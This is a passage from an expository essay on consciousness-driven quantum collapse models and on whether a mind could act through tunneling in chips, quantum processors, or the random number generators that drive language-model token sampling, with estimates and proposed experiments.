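Chalmers and McQueen think almost any theory in which measurement causes collapse faces a similar problem. If measuring can itself be in a superposition, the theory needs a new rule for when collapse happens. If it cannot, measurements may never start or finish. A defender could deny that measurement is the kind of quantity to which the Zeno effect applies, but Chalmers and McQueen argue that this requires either a strong form of dualism or a major revision of the physics.

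### Letting consciousness collapse gradually

Their solution is to allow superpositions of conscious states but make them unstable. They adapt an equation from Philip Pearle's theory of continuous spontaneous localization, in which collapse is gradual. Pearle compared it to two gamblers who start with 60 and 40 dollars and bet a dollar at a time on fair coin tosses until one has everything. The first gambler wins 60 percent of the time. In the same way, the probabilities of the alternatives drift up and down at random until one reaches 1, and each alternative is the outcome as often as the Born rule predicts.

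For a single quantity A, the equation for the quantum state ψ is

dψ = [−(i/ħ)H dt + √λ(A − ⟨A⟩)dW − (λ/2)(A − ⟨A⟩)² dt] ψ

The term containing H gives the ordinary Schrödinger change. ⟨A⟩ is the average value of A in the current state, dW is a small random number, and λ sets the strength of the collapse. If the state has one definite value of A, A − ⟨A⟩ is zero and only the Schrödinger term remains. If the state combines two values, a₁ and a₂, the coherence between them decays at the rate λ(a₁ − a₂)²/2.

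The sleeper can wake because this rate is finite. In the two-well formula for strong decoherence, the electron's crossing rate is 2ω² divided by the rate at which coherence disappears. A complete ban makes the rate of coherence loss infinite, so the electron never crosses, whereas a finite rate only slows the crossing. Under the equation, very different alternatives also collapse quickly while similar ones are hardly affected, so an experience can change through a series of small steps.

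To apply the equation, Chalmers and McQueen need a mathematical description of consciousness. They borrow one from Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the extent that the whole contains information beyond what its parts contain separately. In the theory, a number, Φ, measures the amount of this information, and a more complex structure called a Q-shape represents the full content of an experience. Chalmers and McQueen replace A with quantities that describe the Q-shape.

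Chalmers and McQueen's model implies that people must sometimes be in superpositions of different experiences, and they admit that it is far from clear what this would amount to. If collapse is slow, large superpositions of this kind would be common, which is hard to reconcile with what people notice about their own minds. If collapse is fast, and simple devices also have Q-shapes, experiments on quantum computers could refute the model. Chalmers and McQueen present it as worth exploring, and both have considerable sympathy for other interpretations of quantum mechanics, especially many-worlds.

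### Collapse by amount of consciousness

Okon and Sebastián (2018), in *A Consciousness-Based Quantum Objective Collapse Model*, built on an early presentation of Chalmers and McQueen's ideas. They also use Pearle's gradual collapse, but A is the largest value of Φ in the system, so collapse depends on the amount of integrated information, not the content of the experience. They avoid freezing the same way, by choosing a λ small enough for the Schrödinger term to keep changing the state and large enough to remove superpositions before anyone notices them. They argue that values already acceptable in other spontaneous-collapse theories would work.

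In this model, a chair can be in two places at once as long as nobody is looking. When someone looks, the superposition spreads to the observer's brain and collapses. To explain why people do not notice the brief superposition of experiences, Okon and Sebastián distinguish having an experience from being able to think about and report it. The superposition may end before the person can think about it.

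Chalmers and McQueen object that two different experiences can have the same Φ. They imagine a person in a dark room watching a screen in a superposition of green and blue. Seeing green probably involves as much integrated information as seeing blue. If so, the difference a₁ − a₂ is zero, no collapse occurs, and the person remains in a superposition of the two experiences.

Okon and Sebastián reply that the two colours would also affect the surroundings differently, which would change the observer's brain enough to make the two values of Φ unequal. But a slight inequality may not be enough, because the collapse rate depends on the square of the difference. Alternatives whose Φ differs by one-hundredth as much take 10,000 times longer to collapse. Chalmers and McQueen add that many changes in the surroundings make no difference to what a person experiences. They also calculate that a system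 of two connected units can have the same Φ in two states with different Q-shapes.

Okon and Sebastián intend their model to be compatible with materialism, with consciousness as a physical property like any other. Chalmers and McQueen's model is compatible with either materialism or dualism. Neither model lets a person control which outcome occurs. In both, the collapse equation determines how fast collapse happens and the Born rule gives the probability of each outcome, so someone who intends to reach for a cup cannot make that outcome more likely by trying harder.

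## Do transistors and flash memory offer a comparable site?

Nobody has identified a tunneling trigger in a synapse, but electrons do tunnel in computer chips. They leak through the thin insulators inside transistors, and flash memory relies on tunneling to write and erase data. If a mind needed only an undetermined quantum event to act on, a chip would be a stronger candidate site than a vesicle. But the event must also change what the device does, and engineers design chips so that a single electron rarely changes their behavior.

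### Leakage through a transistor's gate

A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on one electrode, the gate, controls whether current flows through a channel beneath it. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. By the early 2000s, this layer was about 1.2 nanometres of silicon dioxide, roughly five atoms thick, and electrons tunneled through it in large numbers. In 2007, manufacturers began switching to hafnium compounds, which have the same electrical effect at a greater thickness and leak much less. Current processors use about two nanometres of hafnium oxide over a thinner layer of silicon oxide, and run at around 0.7 volts.

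A mind would have a better chance of affecting the older, leakier transistor, so this estimate assumes one with a gate 50 by 100 nanometres at 1 volt. A leakage of 100 amperes per square centimetre, about right for that thickness, sends 30 billion electrons a second through the gate, or one every 30 picoseconds. When each electron crosses is as undetermined as anything in Beck's model. But the charge on the gate is about 900 electrons, and the value changes from 1 to 0 only when the voltage falls below roughly half, which requires moving about 450 electrons.

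The transistor that drives the gate can replace about 600 electrons per picosecond. To leave before it replaces them, all 450 electrons would have to tunnel within about a picosecond, but the expected number in that time is 0.03. If they tunnel independently, the probability is around 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰. Smaller disturbances disappear at the next logic circuit, because each circuit outputs a full-strength voltage even when its input has drifted slightly.

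### Tunneling in flash memory

Solid-state drives and phones use flash memory to keep data without power. Each cell is a transistor with an extra layer in its insulator that traps electrons. As *Reducing Solid-State Drive Read Latency by Optimizing Read-Retry* (2021) explains, more trapped electrons mean a higher threshold voltage, the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on. A cell stores one bit if it has two distinguishable threshold levels and two bits if it has four.

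Writing takes more than 20 volts on the gate, which draws electrons from the channel into the trap. Erasing takes a similar voltage on the silicon underneath, according to *AERO* (2024). *Flash-Cosmos* (2022) gives 200 to 700 microseconds for writing and 3 to 5 milliseconds for erasing.

The high voltage makes the barrier easier to cross by changing its shape. In Fowler–Nordheim tunneling, which *Multilayer Layer Graphene Nanoribbon Flash Memory* (2015) describes, a strong electric field tilts the barrier into a triangle. If the oxide is 7 nanometres thick and the barrier is 3.1 electronvolts high, the usual figure for silicon and its oxide, a field of one volt per nanometre lowers the barrier to the electron's own energy after 3.1 nanometres. The electron then has to tunnel through less than half the oxide's thickness, and the barrier gets lower along the way.

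The tunneling formula that Beck and Eccles used puts an electron's chance of getting through at about one in 30 billion per strike with the field on, and about one in 3 × 10³⁵ with it off. This assumes an effective mass of 0.42 times the electron's normal mass, as is usual in this oxide. The difference, a factor of about 10²⁵, lets the same layer admit electrons in under a millisecond and then hold them for years.

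The moment each electron enters the trap is undetermined, but the memory corrects for the variation by applying the voltage in short pulses and checking the threshold after each one until the cell reaches its target. *Coding scheme for 3D vertical flash memory* (2014) describes a weakness in this method: some loosely held electrons tunnel out immediately after a pulse. One remedy drives them out before the check, so that later pulses can replace them. A mind that delayed a few electrons during writing would usually cause only an extra pulse.

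### Changing a stored value

The number of electrons per level depends on the size of the cell. Most current flash stacks its cells vertically, and *Improving 3D NAND Flash Memory Lifetime by Tolerating Early Retention Loss* (2018) notes that these cells are much larger than those in the latest flat designs. For example, a gate 30 nanometres long that wraps around a column 100 nanometres wide, with 8 nanometres of oxide between the gate and the trap, has a capacitance of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ farads. At that capacitance, 250 trapped electrons raise the threshold by one volt. If neighbouring levels are one volt apart and the reading voltage lies midway between them, about 125 electrons must leave before the cell gives a wrong value.

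Practically no electrons would leave through a flawless oxide. Real cells lose charge mainly through defects, and heat and repeated use make the loss worse. Suppose this cell loses 25 electrons a year, each independently of the others. If the expected loss over some shorter period, μ, is small, the chance of losing 125 electrons in that period is about μ¹²⁵/125!.

| Period | Expected loss | Chance of losing at least 125 electrons |
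|---|---|---|
| One year | 25 | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| One second | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹⁷² |

To influence a decision now, a mind would need the event in the second row. That event is far less likely than even the one Summhammer's model requires in a neuron, which has a probability of around 10⁻⁴⁰⁴.

A mind might have more success with a cell whose threshold is already so close to the reading voltage that one electron changes the result. A large drive has trillions of cells, including some like this. But ordinary electrical noise also changes the result in those cells, so drives store extra bits that can typically correct dozens of errors in each kilobyte. To alter the data, the mind would have to change the results of more cells in the same block than the extra bits can correct.

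### Comparison with a synapse

| | Trigger in Beck's model | Transistor gate | Flash cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles that must tunnel | 1 | about 450 | about 125 |
| Time available | 1 picosecond | 1 picosecond | 1 second |
| Probability | 0.25 | 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰ | 10⁻⁹⁷² |

The first column describes a hypothetical trigger, and the other two describe typical devices. If Beck were right, one crossing would open a vesicle and release thousands of transmitter molecules. Most single releases would still not affect whether the receiving neuron fires, but one could when the neuron is close to its threshold. Unlike in a flash drive, no circuit then compares the result with a correct value.

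One kind of event in chips, radioactive decay, is similarly amplified. Traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging emit alpha particles, which escape from their nuclei by tunneling. A single alpha particle can free more than a million electrons in silicon, enough to flip a bit in working memory. A mind that could select the moment of a decay could therefore cause an error, if a suitable nucleus was in the right place and its particle went in the right direction. Manufacturers purify the packaging to make such errors rare, and important computers also correct them.

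### Would observation hold a stored bit in place?

Stapp's mechanism does not require an improbable event, so the figures above do not rule it out. But two circuits already hold each bit in a processor's working memory by supplying each other's input. If one circuit's voltage drifts, the other restores it within picoseconds.

The bit's surroundings also monitor it constantly. A 1 and a 0 differ in the positions of hundreds of electrons, so they affect the surrounding atoms differently. Vibrating atoms might remove even a single electron's coherence at a rate of about 10¹³ per second, the same rate as in the estimate for the brain. A thousand questions a second would slow the electron's escape by only one part in ten billion, adding three hundredths of a second to the life of a bit that would otherwise last ten years.

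This estimate is generous for flash, because an electron leaking from a trap behaves much like an atom undergoing exponential decay. For a barrier of 3.1 electronvolts, questions would slow the leak only if they came about every 0.2 femtoseconds.

A chip also lacks the alternatives on which effort is supposed to act. *From Quantum Nonlocality to Mind-Brain Interaction* (Stapp, 2000) traces those alternatives in the brain to vesicle release. The electrons in a chip have many possible paths too, but practically all of them produce the same bits, so a question about those bits would almost always get the answer that the circuit's design guarantees.

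### Kleiner and Ludwig's theorem

The philosopher Johannes Kleiner and the physicist Tim Ludwig turned the reliability of chips into a general argument about machine consciousness. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *The case for neurons*, call consciousness "dynamically relevant" if a conscious system changes over time differently from what a theory without consciousness would predict. Their informal version has three premises:

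1. Verification prevents or suppresses any effect that would change a processor's computation.
2. If consciousness is dynamically relevant and an AI system is conscious, some effect changes the system's computation.
3. AI systems run on verified processors.

It follows that if consciousness is dynamically relevant, AI systems on such processors are not conscious. Kleiner and Ludwig do not try to prove that it is dynamically relevant. Interactionist dualists already accept this assumption, as do some materialists, such as those who think that new causal powers emerge in complex systems.

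Before a processor is manufactured, engineers use simulations and formal proofs to check that its design will carry out the specified instructions. After manufacture, they test the physical chip. Kleiner and Ludwig say that electrons tunneling through the gate oxide could make the design check fail, and that designers must control this effect.

The formal proof also covers effects below the level of the computation. In their notation, k is the way a system changes over time, F is the fundamental physical theory without consciousness, and an asterisk marks what really happens. Verification requires that

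k_F = k_computation = k*

when all three are described as computations. Suppose that an AI system is conscious during some run. Kleiner and Ludwig assume that whether an AI system is conscious depends only on its computation. A run that followed F exactly and carried out the same computation would therefore be conscious too. But dynamical relevance means that no conscious run follows F exactly, which is a contradiction.

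The argument depends largely on that assumption. A dualist could reject it and say that a mind attached to a chip nudges electrons without changing the value of any bit. The theorem would not exclude such a mind, but the mind could not affect anything the machine writes or does.

Kleiner and Ludwig's step from one chip to a whole AI system is also open to challenge. They argue that verification carries over because each processor's output is the next one's input. Someone who believes in strongly emergent powers would expect the whole system to do things that tests of its parts cannot reveal. Engineers can check this by running the same program with the same inputs on different chips and comparing every bit. A systematic difference that no known fault explained would be evidence against the theorem's first premise.

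### Replies to the theorem

One objection that Kleiner and Ludwig answer is that verification is imperfect and leaves some "wiggle room". They reply that the remaining errors are probably random, whereas consciousness should have systematic effects. This is reasonable, since engineers look for and remove regular patterns of error.

Another objection is that the theorem wrongly rules out consciousness in any deterministic system. Kleiner and Ludwig answer that a verified chip must follow a formal specification that does not refer to consciousness, whereas a deterministic brain could follow laws in which consciousness plays a part. The theorem therefore does not apply to biological tissue, which nobody has designed and verified.

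If engineers verified a probabilistic processor, consciousness could affect which outcome occurred but not the probabilities. Kleiner and Ludwig doubt that this would leave enough freedom for a systematic effect. Eccles's proposal has the same difficulty, because the Born rule fixes the probabilities of quantum outcomes.

Nobody else appears to have published a detailed rebuttal, but some other accounts of consciousness avoid the conclusion. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, argue that consciousness, if it is computational, depends on a system's own causal organisation. They point out that whether a voltage opens a transistor's gate is a physical fact, even though calling that voltage "1" is a convention. If consciousness is a pattern of such facts, it can help explain what a chip does without making the chip depart from its specification, so it would not be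 dynamically relevant in the theorem's sense.

Some dualists could also accept that chips can be conscious. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) note in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that even if dualism is true, a law of nature might give experiences to anything with the right computational organisation. But on an ordinary chip, those experiences could not change the result of a calculation, so this option does not help an interactionist.

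Brownstein (2025), in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, reaches a conclusion close to the theorem's by different reasoning. He proposes that experiences steer quantum outcomes and accepts that the Born rule would need changing. He also suggests that computer circuits may never be conscious because they lack the finely adjusted microscopic states that such steering would require. He supports the proposal with a philosophical argument about how people can report their experiences, and offers no measurements of brains or circuits.

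Kleiner and Ludwig have also become more cautious about their main assumption. In their 2023 preprint, *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious*, they wrote that there was a "very good, if not compelling" reason to accept it, since experiments on consciousness rely on reports influenced by consciousness. In the published paper, they make the same argument but conclude only that the assumption is plausible.

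### Stapp's assumption about other systems

Stapp's theory is more open to conscious machines. In his October 2000 paper on decoherence, Stapp assumes that only the brain's physical structure makes it special, so that "other systems with similar functional structure should exhibit similar behaviour". He adds that if the theory is right, engineers could develop a large-scale quantum effect that living things already use. In the March paper, he associates every collapse with a "quantum information processor" that poses the question, and supposes that some kind of experience accompanies each one.

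His assumption conflicts with the theorem only if a program can supply the relevant structure. A chip that simulates a brain can reproduce the pattern of signals between neurons, but in Stapp's theory the brain must also contain real alternatives that can be sorted by its questions. A simulation on a verified chip calculates one course of events, or chooses among several using numbers from an outside source. Its hardware does not contain a mixture of different actions in the way Stapp thinks a brain does.

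To meet his conditions, a machine would have to leave some physical outcomes open and let them determine its behaviour. Conventional chip design works against this at every stage. Kleiner and Ludwig suggest that if consciousness improves information processing, engineers who want that benefit should take theories of consciousness into account when designing hardware.

### Zeno effects in quantum processors

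Quantum processors do leave outcomes open, because their qubits stay in superpositions long enough to interfere. Thorbeck and colleagues' experiment at IBM showed that measurement can slow or speed up a qubit's decay. Suppose that a weak signal would move a qubit from one state to the other in 100 microseconds. If the control equipment made an ideal measurement every microsecond, the chance of the qubit leaving its initial state at any point during those 100 microseconds would fall to about 2.5 percent. Measuring at a realistic rate therefore makes a large difference to a qubit, unlike to an ordinary memory cell.

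In these experiments, the measurements that Stapp calls questions are made with microwave pulses that a conventional computer schedules. Any additional measurement of a qubit's state would be detectable because it would remove the qubit's coherence. The best superconducting qubits stay coherent for about a millisecond, so unexplained measurements can't occur much more than a thousand times a second. Some trapped ions have stayed coherent for over ten minutes, which limits unexplained measurements to about one every ten minutes. Stapp could reply that a few qubits are too simple to have a mind, but the same check would apply to larger processors as their coherence improves.

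Kleiner and Ludwig leave quantum computers as a possible exception to their theorem. It is not yet clear how engineers will verify these machines, and any method will probably have to take the idea of measurement for granted. If consciousness is involved in measurement, it might have a systematic effect that verification does not remove. If consciousness is not involved, they expect verification to exclude its effects, as on an ordinary chip.

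### Chalmers and McQueen's test

Chalmers and McQueen propose using a quantum computer to test their model, in which superpositions of different experiences are unstable. Under integrated information theory, on which the model relies, even some two-unit systems are slightly conscious. An experimenter could put such a system into a superposition of two states with different experiences and look for interference. Interference that matched the predictions of standard quantum mechanics would count against any version of the model in which collapse is fast.

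Chalmers and McQueen first consider a Fredkin gate, which swaps two bits if a third, the control bit, is 1 and leaves them unchanged if it is 0. If the control bit is in a superposition, the result is a superposition of swapping and not swapping. Physicists built a quantum version in 2016, and the superposition persisted. This does not refute the model, because information in the gate flows only forwards, and the theory usually assigns no consciousness to a system without feedback.

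McQueen, Durham and Müller (2026), in *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*, describe a simple system with feedback. Two photons, each with a polarisation that represents 0 or 1, travel through optical cables that cross and return to their starting points, so locations A and B exchange values on every round. If A starts at 0 and B starts in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, the pair is in a superposition of two states that the model associates with different experiences.

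Even under the theory, whether these cables are conscious depends on how one divides them into units. If the units are the photons, the system has no integrated information, because each photon carries its own polarisation with it and neither affects the other. It does have some if the units are the two locations, since each location's state depends on the other's previous state. McQueen and colleagues choose the locations because the theory holds that the correct description is the one with the most integrated information. A critic could reasonably count the need for this choice against the theory.

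They also find that the collapse equation becomes complicated even for this system if superpositions of very different experiences must collapse faster than superpositions of similar ones, as the model requires. The pair has four basic states. Two states that differ in one bit are a distance a apart in experience, and two that differ in both bits are a larger distance b apart. With a single collapse quantity, each state corresponds to a point on a line, and the distance between two points sets the rate of collapse.

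The four points cannot fit on a line. If 00 is at zero, then 01 and 10 must be the same distance from it without coinciding, so they lie on opposite sides. The state 11 must be equally far from 01 and 10, which puts it at zero as well. But 00 and 11 are supposed to be far apart, and with both at zero, a superposition of them would never collapse.

Adding more collapse quantities solves the problem, since in two dimensions the states can be the corners of a square. But the number needed grows quickly. In the latest version of integrated information theory, one five-unit system's experience involves more than 13,000 relations, and McQueen and colleagues argue that the equation would need a corresponding number of terms. The experiment may be feasible, but it would test a much more complicated theory than Chalmers and McQueen hoped for.

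Chalmers and McQueen expect quantum computers to keep showing interference in larger systems. Someone defending the view that consciousness causes collapse could then require a minimum amount of integrated information for consciousness, propose a slower collapse, or adopt a different theory of consciousness. Chalmers and McQueen also suggest a more demanding test for the distant future, in which a quantum computer would simulate a whole human brain. A loss of interference that ordinary decoherence could not explain would suggest that the brain's computational structure causes collapse. If the interference remained, some biological feature missing from the simulation might still cause collapse.

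Neither test would show a mind controlling an outcome, because the model keeps the Born rule.

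## Could a hardware random number generator serve as one?

A hardware random number generator makes random bits from a physical process such as thermal noise or photon detection. It is the closest thing in a computer to the trigger Beck and Eccles proposed, because engineers build it to amplify a microscopic chance event into a full-strength 0 or 1. A mind that could select the event would not have to move hundreds of electrons at once, but whether it could steer the computer's behaviour depends on what the computer does with the bit.

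### Physical sources of chance

The generator in Intel's processors contains a latch, the same kind of self-correcting circuit that holds a bit in working memory. In the generator, the latch starts each cycle balanced between 0 and 1, then settles at one of them. Intel engineers reported at the Hot Chips conference that this happens about three billion times a second and that thermal noise determines the result.

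If one side of the latch has a capacitance of one femtofarad, a plausible value for a small circuit, thermal noise typically shifts its voltage by about 2 millivolts, which corresponds to the charge of 13 electrons. The latch amplifies that shift to full voltage. One extra electron on that side would change about 3 percent of the bits, whereas changing the value on the transistor gate described earlier took about 450 electrons.

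The generator would counteract a steady push towards 1s, however. Electronic Design's *Understanding Intel's Ivy Bridge Random Number Generator* explains that a tuning circuit keeps the latch balanced by adjusting it in steps smaller than the thermal noise. If 1s became too common, the circuit would make 0s more likely. A mind would have to select particular bits instead.

Other generators use different sources:

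- **Oscillator jitter.** A signal runs round a loop of circuits, and noise slightly varies the time of each lap. If a lap takes one nanosecond and varies by one picosecond, the variation takes about 250,000 laps to reach half a lap, so one good bit reflects a great many small disturbances. Herrero-Collantes and Garcia-Escartin (2016), in *Quantum Random Number Generators*, describe a processor from VIA Technologies that combines several such oscillators.
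- **Diode noise.** Electrons cross a junction one at a time, so the current fluctuates, an effect called shot noise. At one microampere, about 6,200 electrons cross in a nanosecond, and chance typically varies that number by about 80. In some diodes, the electrons tunnel across.
- **Photon detection.** A single photon meets a half-silvered mirror with a detector on each side. Its state combines both paths, and the Born rule gives each detector a probability of one half. One detection produces one bit.

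Photon detection is the clearest case of a quantum source of randomness. Shot noise is also quantum, but Mannalath, Mishra and Pathak (2022) note in *A Comprehensive Review of Quantum Random Number Generators* that it is hard to separate from the thermal noise in the same circuit. Stipčević (2011) says in *Quantum random number generators and their use in cryptography* that nobody can strictly prove that the output of oscillator-based generators is random.

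Physicists disagree about whether thermal noise is fundamentally random. *Quantum noise extraction from the interference of laser pulses* (2019) classes noise as classical if it is fundamentally deterministic and someone could in principle predict or control it. Many engineers would put thermal noise in that class. *Bird's-eye view on Noise-Based Logic* (2014) argues that thermal noise in a conductor is as fundamentally random as the output of a quantum generator.

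A mind that selects outcomes could choose the bit only if the earlier physical state does not already settle it. Thermal noise may also leave the bit open, if collisions amplify small quantum differences. A generator differs from other warm matter because it amplifies that noise. The photon device is still the better site, because the mind would need to select only one event rather than the combined result of many collisions. All of this assumes that collapse is real.

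### From noise to a token

Computers rarely use raw noise directly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets separate requirements for the noise source, the algorithm that expands its output, and the way the two are combined. In *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator (RBG) Constructions*, Barker, Kelsey and colleagues (2025) state that the combined system should produce output that nobody with limited computing power can distinguish from ideal randomness.

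Intel (2025) describes how its own generator does this:

1. The noise source produces raw bits.
2. Health tests compare patterns in these bits with the expected frequencies, both in short samples and across a window of 65,536 bits. If the source fails, the generator stops.
3. A conditioner uses AES, a standard cipher, to condense 512 raw bits into 128.
4. The 128 bits become the seed of a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that expands a short starting value into a long sequence that looks random. This one encrypts successive counter values with AES.
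5. Each seed yields at most 1,022 numbers of 64 bits, which wait in a queue until a program asks for them.

The health tests would not necessarily detect a mind's influence. Raising the share of 1s from 50 to 51 percent would add about 655 1s to the window, roughly five times the usual chance variation for fair bits. But Intel designed the tests to catch a failing source, and the conditioner exists partly because raw noise can be uneven. A mind that selected one ordinary-looking pattern of 512 bits would pass every test.

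Stapp's mechanism fits this hardware less well. If repeated observations held the latch's output at one value, the generator would produce long runs of the same bit, which the health tests are designed to detect. The observations would also have to be repeated faster than decoherence occurs.

Programs that run neural networks often add another pseudorandom generator. Antunes (2025), in *The influence of the random numbers quality on the results*, lists the defaults in two widely used software libraries: the Mersenne Twister in PyTorch and Philox in TensorFlow. The hardware may supply only the seed for this generator. If a programmer types in a fixed seed instead, no physical chance is involved.

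A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program then uses a random number between 0 and 1 to pick one. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes the usual method, which gives each token a share of that range equal to its probability. For example:

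| Next token | Probability | Random numbers that select it |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.6 | 0 to 0.6 |
| no | 0.3 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| perhaps | 0.1 | 0.9 to 1 |

A draw of 0.93 selects "perhaps". With greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token, here "yes", and makes no random draw, so the generator has no influence on the text. (Two greedy runs can still differ slightly if the processors add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.) Greedy decoding can produce fluent, relevant text, so the fluency and relevance do not come from the generator.

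### Steering the text

Suppose a mind wants the program to choose "perhaps". If the program takes a new number directly from a photon device for each token, the mind could make the first four bits all 1s, which puts the number above 0.93 and selects "perhaps". More generally, the mind must bring about an outcome that had a probability of 0.1. This is close to what Eccles's theory requires at a single synapse, except that the mind must also know which numbers correspond to "perhaps", and that range changes with every token because the model recalculates the probabilities.

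Conditioning makes the task harder. The RDSEED instruction on Intel's processors supplies fresh conditioned noise for each request. About one raw pattern in ten still leads to "perhaps", but the cipher scrambles the relationship between input and output, so no simple rule identifies the right patterns. Someone choosing a pattern by trial and error would need about ten attempts.

Suppose the mind wants k tokens in a row, each with a probability of 0.1. If each token gets a fresh random draw, the mind can select them one at a time, in about 10 × k attempts in total. If one seed determines the whole reply, a single choice has to produce all k tokens, and only about one seed in 10ᵏ does so.

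| Tokens to steer | Attempts with fresh draws | Attempts with one seed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 50 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 200 | 10²⁰ |

The chance that the k tokens appear without any influence is one in 10ᵏ in both cases. But with one seed, the mind must work out the whole passage in advance and find a seed that leads to it through an algorithm designed to be unpredictable. Trying 10²⁰ seeds at a billion a second would take about 3,200 years.

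A suitable seed may not even exist. A 64-bit seed has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so on average about two of them would produce a given run of 19 such tokens, and most runs of 20 would have none. With a 128-bit seed, the limit is about 38 tokens, which is only a few sentences.

Some pseudorandom generators are easier to work backwards than others. Intel notes that anyone who sees 624 outputs of the Mersenne Twister can predict all the rest, so a mind that knew enough mathematics might calculate an internal state that produces the numbers it wants. But if the Twister's seed came from Intel's pseudorandom generator, the mind would still have to make AES output the right seed, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying possibilities one by one.

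The timing also makes this difficult, because Intel's generator fills its queue and then switches off until programs use the numbers. On an idle machine, the physical events that produced the next few numbers may therefore have happened before anyone typed the prompt. All the processor's cores share the generator, so the mind would also have to foresee which program would take which number.

A defender could reply that the mind doesn't calculate anything, but wills the finished sentence, and whichever raw bits lead to that sentence then occur. This avoids the search for the right bits by assuming that an intention automatically brings about the physical events it requires, much as Eccles assumed that each psychon already belongs to the right dendron. The outcome is still as improbable as before, and if a mind regularly achieved it, the results would depart from the Born rule, as they would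 if a mind influenced a synapse.

The departure would be much easier to measure here, because a language model calculates the probability of each token before the draw, and a program can record both the probability and the result. If a mind raised the frequency of tokens it wanted from 10 to 11 percent, about 22,500 such draws would be enough to detect the change at five standard deviations, and a busy service makes that many within seconds. Experimenters would need to specify the wanted tokens in advance.

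For decades, parapsychologists have reported that people can slightly influence random number generators with their minds, but in 2000 three laboratories, including one that had reported the effect, jointly tried to reproduce it and failed.

### Schilling's proposed experiment

In 2025 the physicist Andreas Schilling, in *Randomness, Quantum Uncertainty, and Emergence*, proposed testing whether quantum chance affects how well a neural network learns. He hypothesized that complex systems close to chaos follow an unknown ordering principle that acts through changes small enough for the uncertainty principle to allow. The hypothesis requires no long-lived superposition, so Tegmark's decoherence times are not evidence against it.

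Two otherwise identical networks would train on the same data. At the points where small changes matter most, one would use random numbers from an algorithm and the other would use numbers from a quantum device. Experimenters would compare the networks' speed or accuracy. If the quantum network did reliably better and no other explanation worked, Schilling would infer a new law of nature that deterministic copies of a system cannot reproduce. Equal performance would count against the hypothesis. But he does not predict the size of the effect or specify exactly where the quantum numbers should enter, so a defender could blame a negative result on the choice of network.

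Nobody appears to have run the experiment. The May 2026 version of *Randomness, Quantum Uncertainty, and Emergence* still presents it as a proposal. Two earlier studies did something similar, but they used quantum random numbers only to set a network's initial connection strengths.

Bird, Ekárt and Faria (2019), in *On the Effects of Pseudo and Quantum Random Number Generators*, compared 25 neural networks that used quantum random numbers with 25 that used pseudorandom numbers on several tasks. The quantum group was 2.82 percentage points more accurate at classifying recordings of brain activity, but only 0.02 points more accurate at recognising handwritten digits. Decision trees, another kind of learning program, did slightly worse with quantum random numbers. Bird and colleagues concluded that the effect probably depends on the data.

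In *On the effects of biased quantum random numbers* (2021), Heese, Wolter and colleagues pointed out that the earlier study had not examined the statistics of its quantum numbers. The IBM quantum processor they used produced a 0 about 51 percent of the time, and its output failed most standard tests of randomness. They therefore compared quantum and pseudorandom numbers, each with and without such a bias. Across three tasks, with 31 training runs for each of the four sources, they found no statistically significant difference.

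This result does not refute Schilling, because Heese and colleagues read their quantum numbers from stored files. The numbers were fixed before training began, so no ordering principle could have adjusted them to the network as it learned. A proper test would draw the numbers live during training and would need many runs. If accuracy varies by 0.1 percentage points from run to run, detecting a difference of 0.02 points at five standard deviations takes about 1,250 runs of each network.

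A poor pseudorandom generator could also produce a false positive. Antunes trained a digit-recognition network with several generators and found accuracies of about 97.4 percent with the good ones and 94.4 percent with one known to be defective. An experimenter who compared a quantum device with the defective generator might wrongly attribute a three-point advantage to quantum physics.

Schilling suggests starting with networks built from memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. These networks generate their own physical randomness, and engineers have reported that they can outperform software. But the advantage could come from their different way of calculating, so this shortcut would provide weak evidence.

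Recording the quantum numbers would allow a better check. If a quantum network does unusually well, experimenters could feed the same numbers to networks with different starting points or training data. If the advantage remains, the numbers probably just have useful statistical properties. If it disappears, but live draws keep producing it in new networks, the numbers must be adjusting to each network. That would conflict with Schilling's statement that his principle obeys the known laws, because the Born rule does not allow the outcomes to depend on what would help a network. He expects each run's numbers to look statistically normal, with patterns appearing only over longer periods.

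Even then, the result would support an ordering principle in nature, which need not involve a mind.

### The machine's own mind or an outside one

If a mind did influence the generator, that mind would not have to belong to the machine. Eccles placed the mind's influence at synapses in the brain, which are part of the network that carries out the intention. A generator is separate from the language model that uses it. Its noise source receives no information about the conversation, and it supplies numbers to every program on the chip, including those that make encryption keys. In a data centre, it may be in a different machine from the processors that run the model. A mind belonging to the model would therefore have to act on a separate device, just as an outside mind would.

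A supporter of machine minds could answer that the model and the generator form one system, whose mind acts wherever an outcome is left open. Kleiner and Ludwig's theorem does not directly exclude this, because it applies to the calculations of a verified processor, and the noise is an input to those calculations. But the supporter would then need to explain why the mind belongs to the language model and not to another program that uses the same generator.

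In *The Staggering Implications of Non-Deterministic AI (Part 1)*, the writer Charles Eisenstein compares a language model to the I Ching, a Chinese book that people consult by tossing coins. He proposes that non-human beings communicate through the model by influencing its random seed. He regards the AI itself as only a vehicle, and says that greedy decoding would prevent these beings from communicating through it. His evidence is that some users find the replies uncannily relevant to their lives. He acknowledges the conventional explanation, that the model uses cues from the conversation and draws on similar writing in its training data. It would help to have users rate replies without knowing whether the seed came from live noise or from a list fixed in advance.

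Separating the machine's influence from a person's would take a further experiment. If the machine's mind were responsible, the effect should continue when nobody is present and stop when a simple dice program uses the same generator. If a user were responsible, the effect should follow that person's intentions and also occur with the dice program. Eisenstein's beings could produce either pattern, so neither result would be evidence against them.
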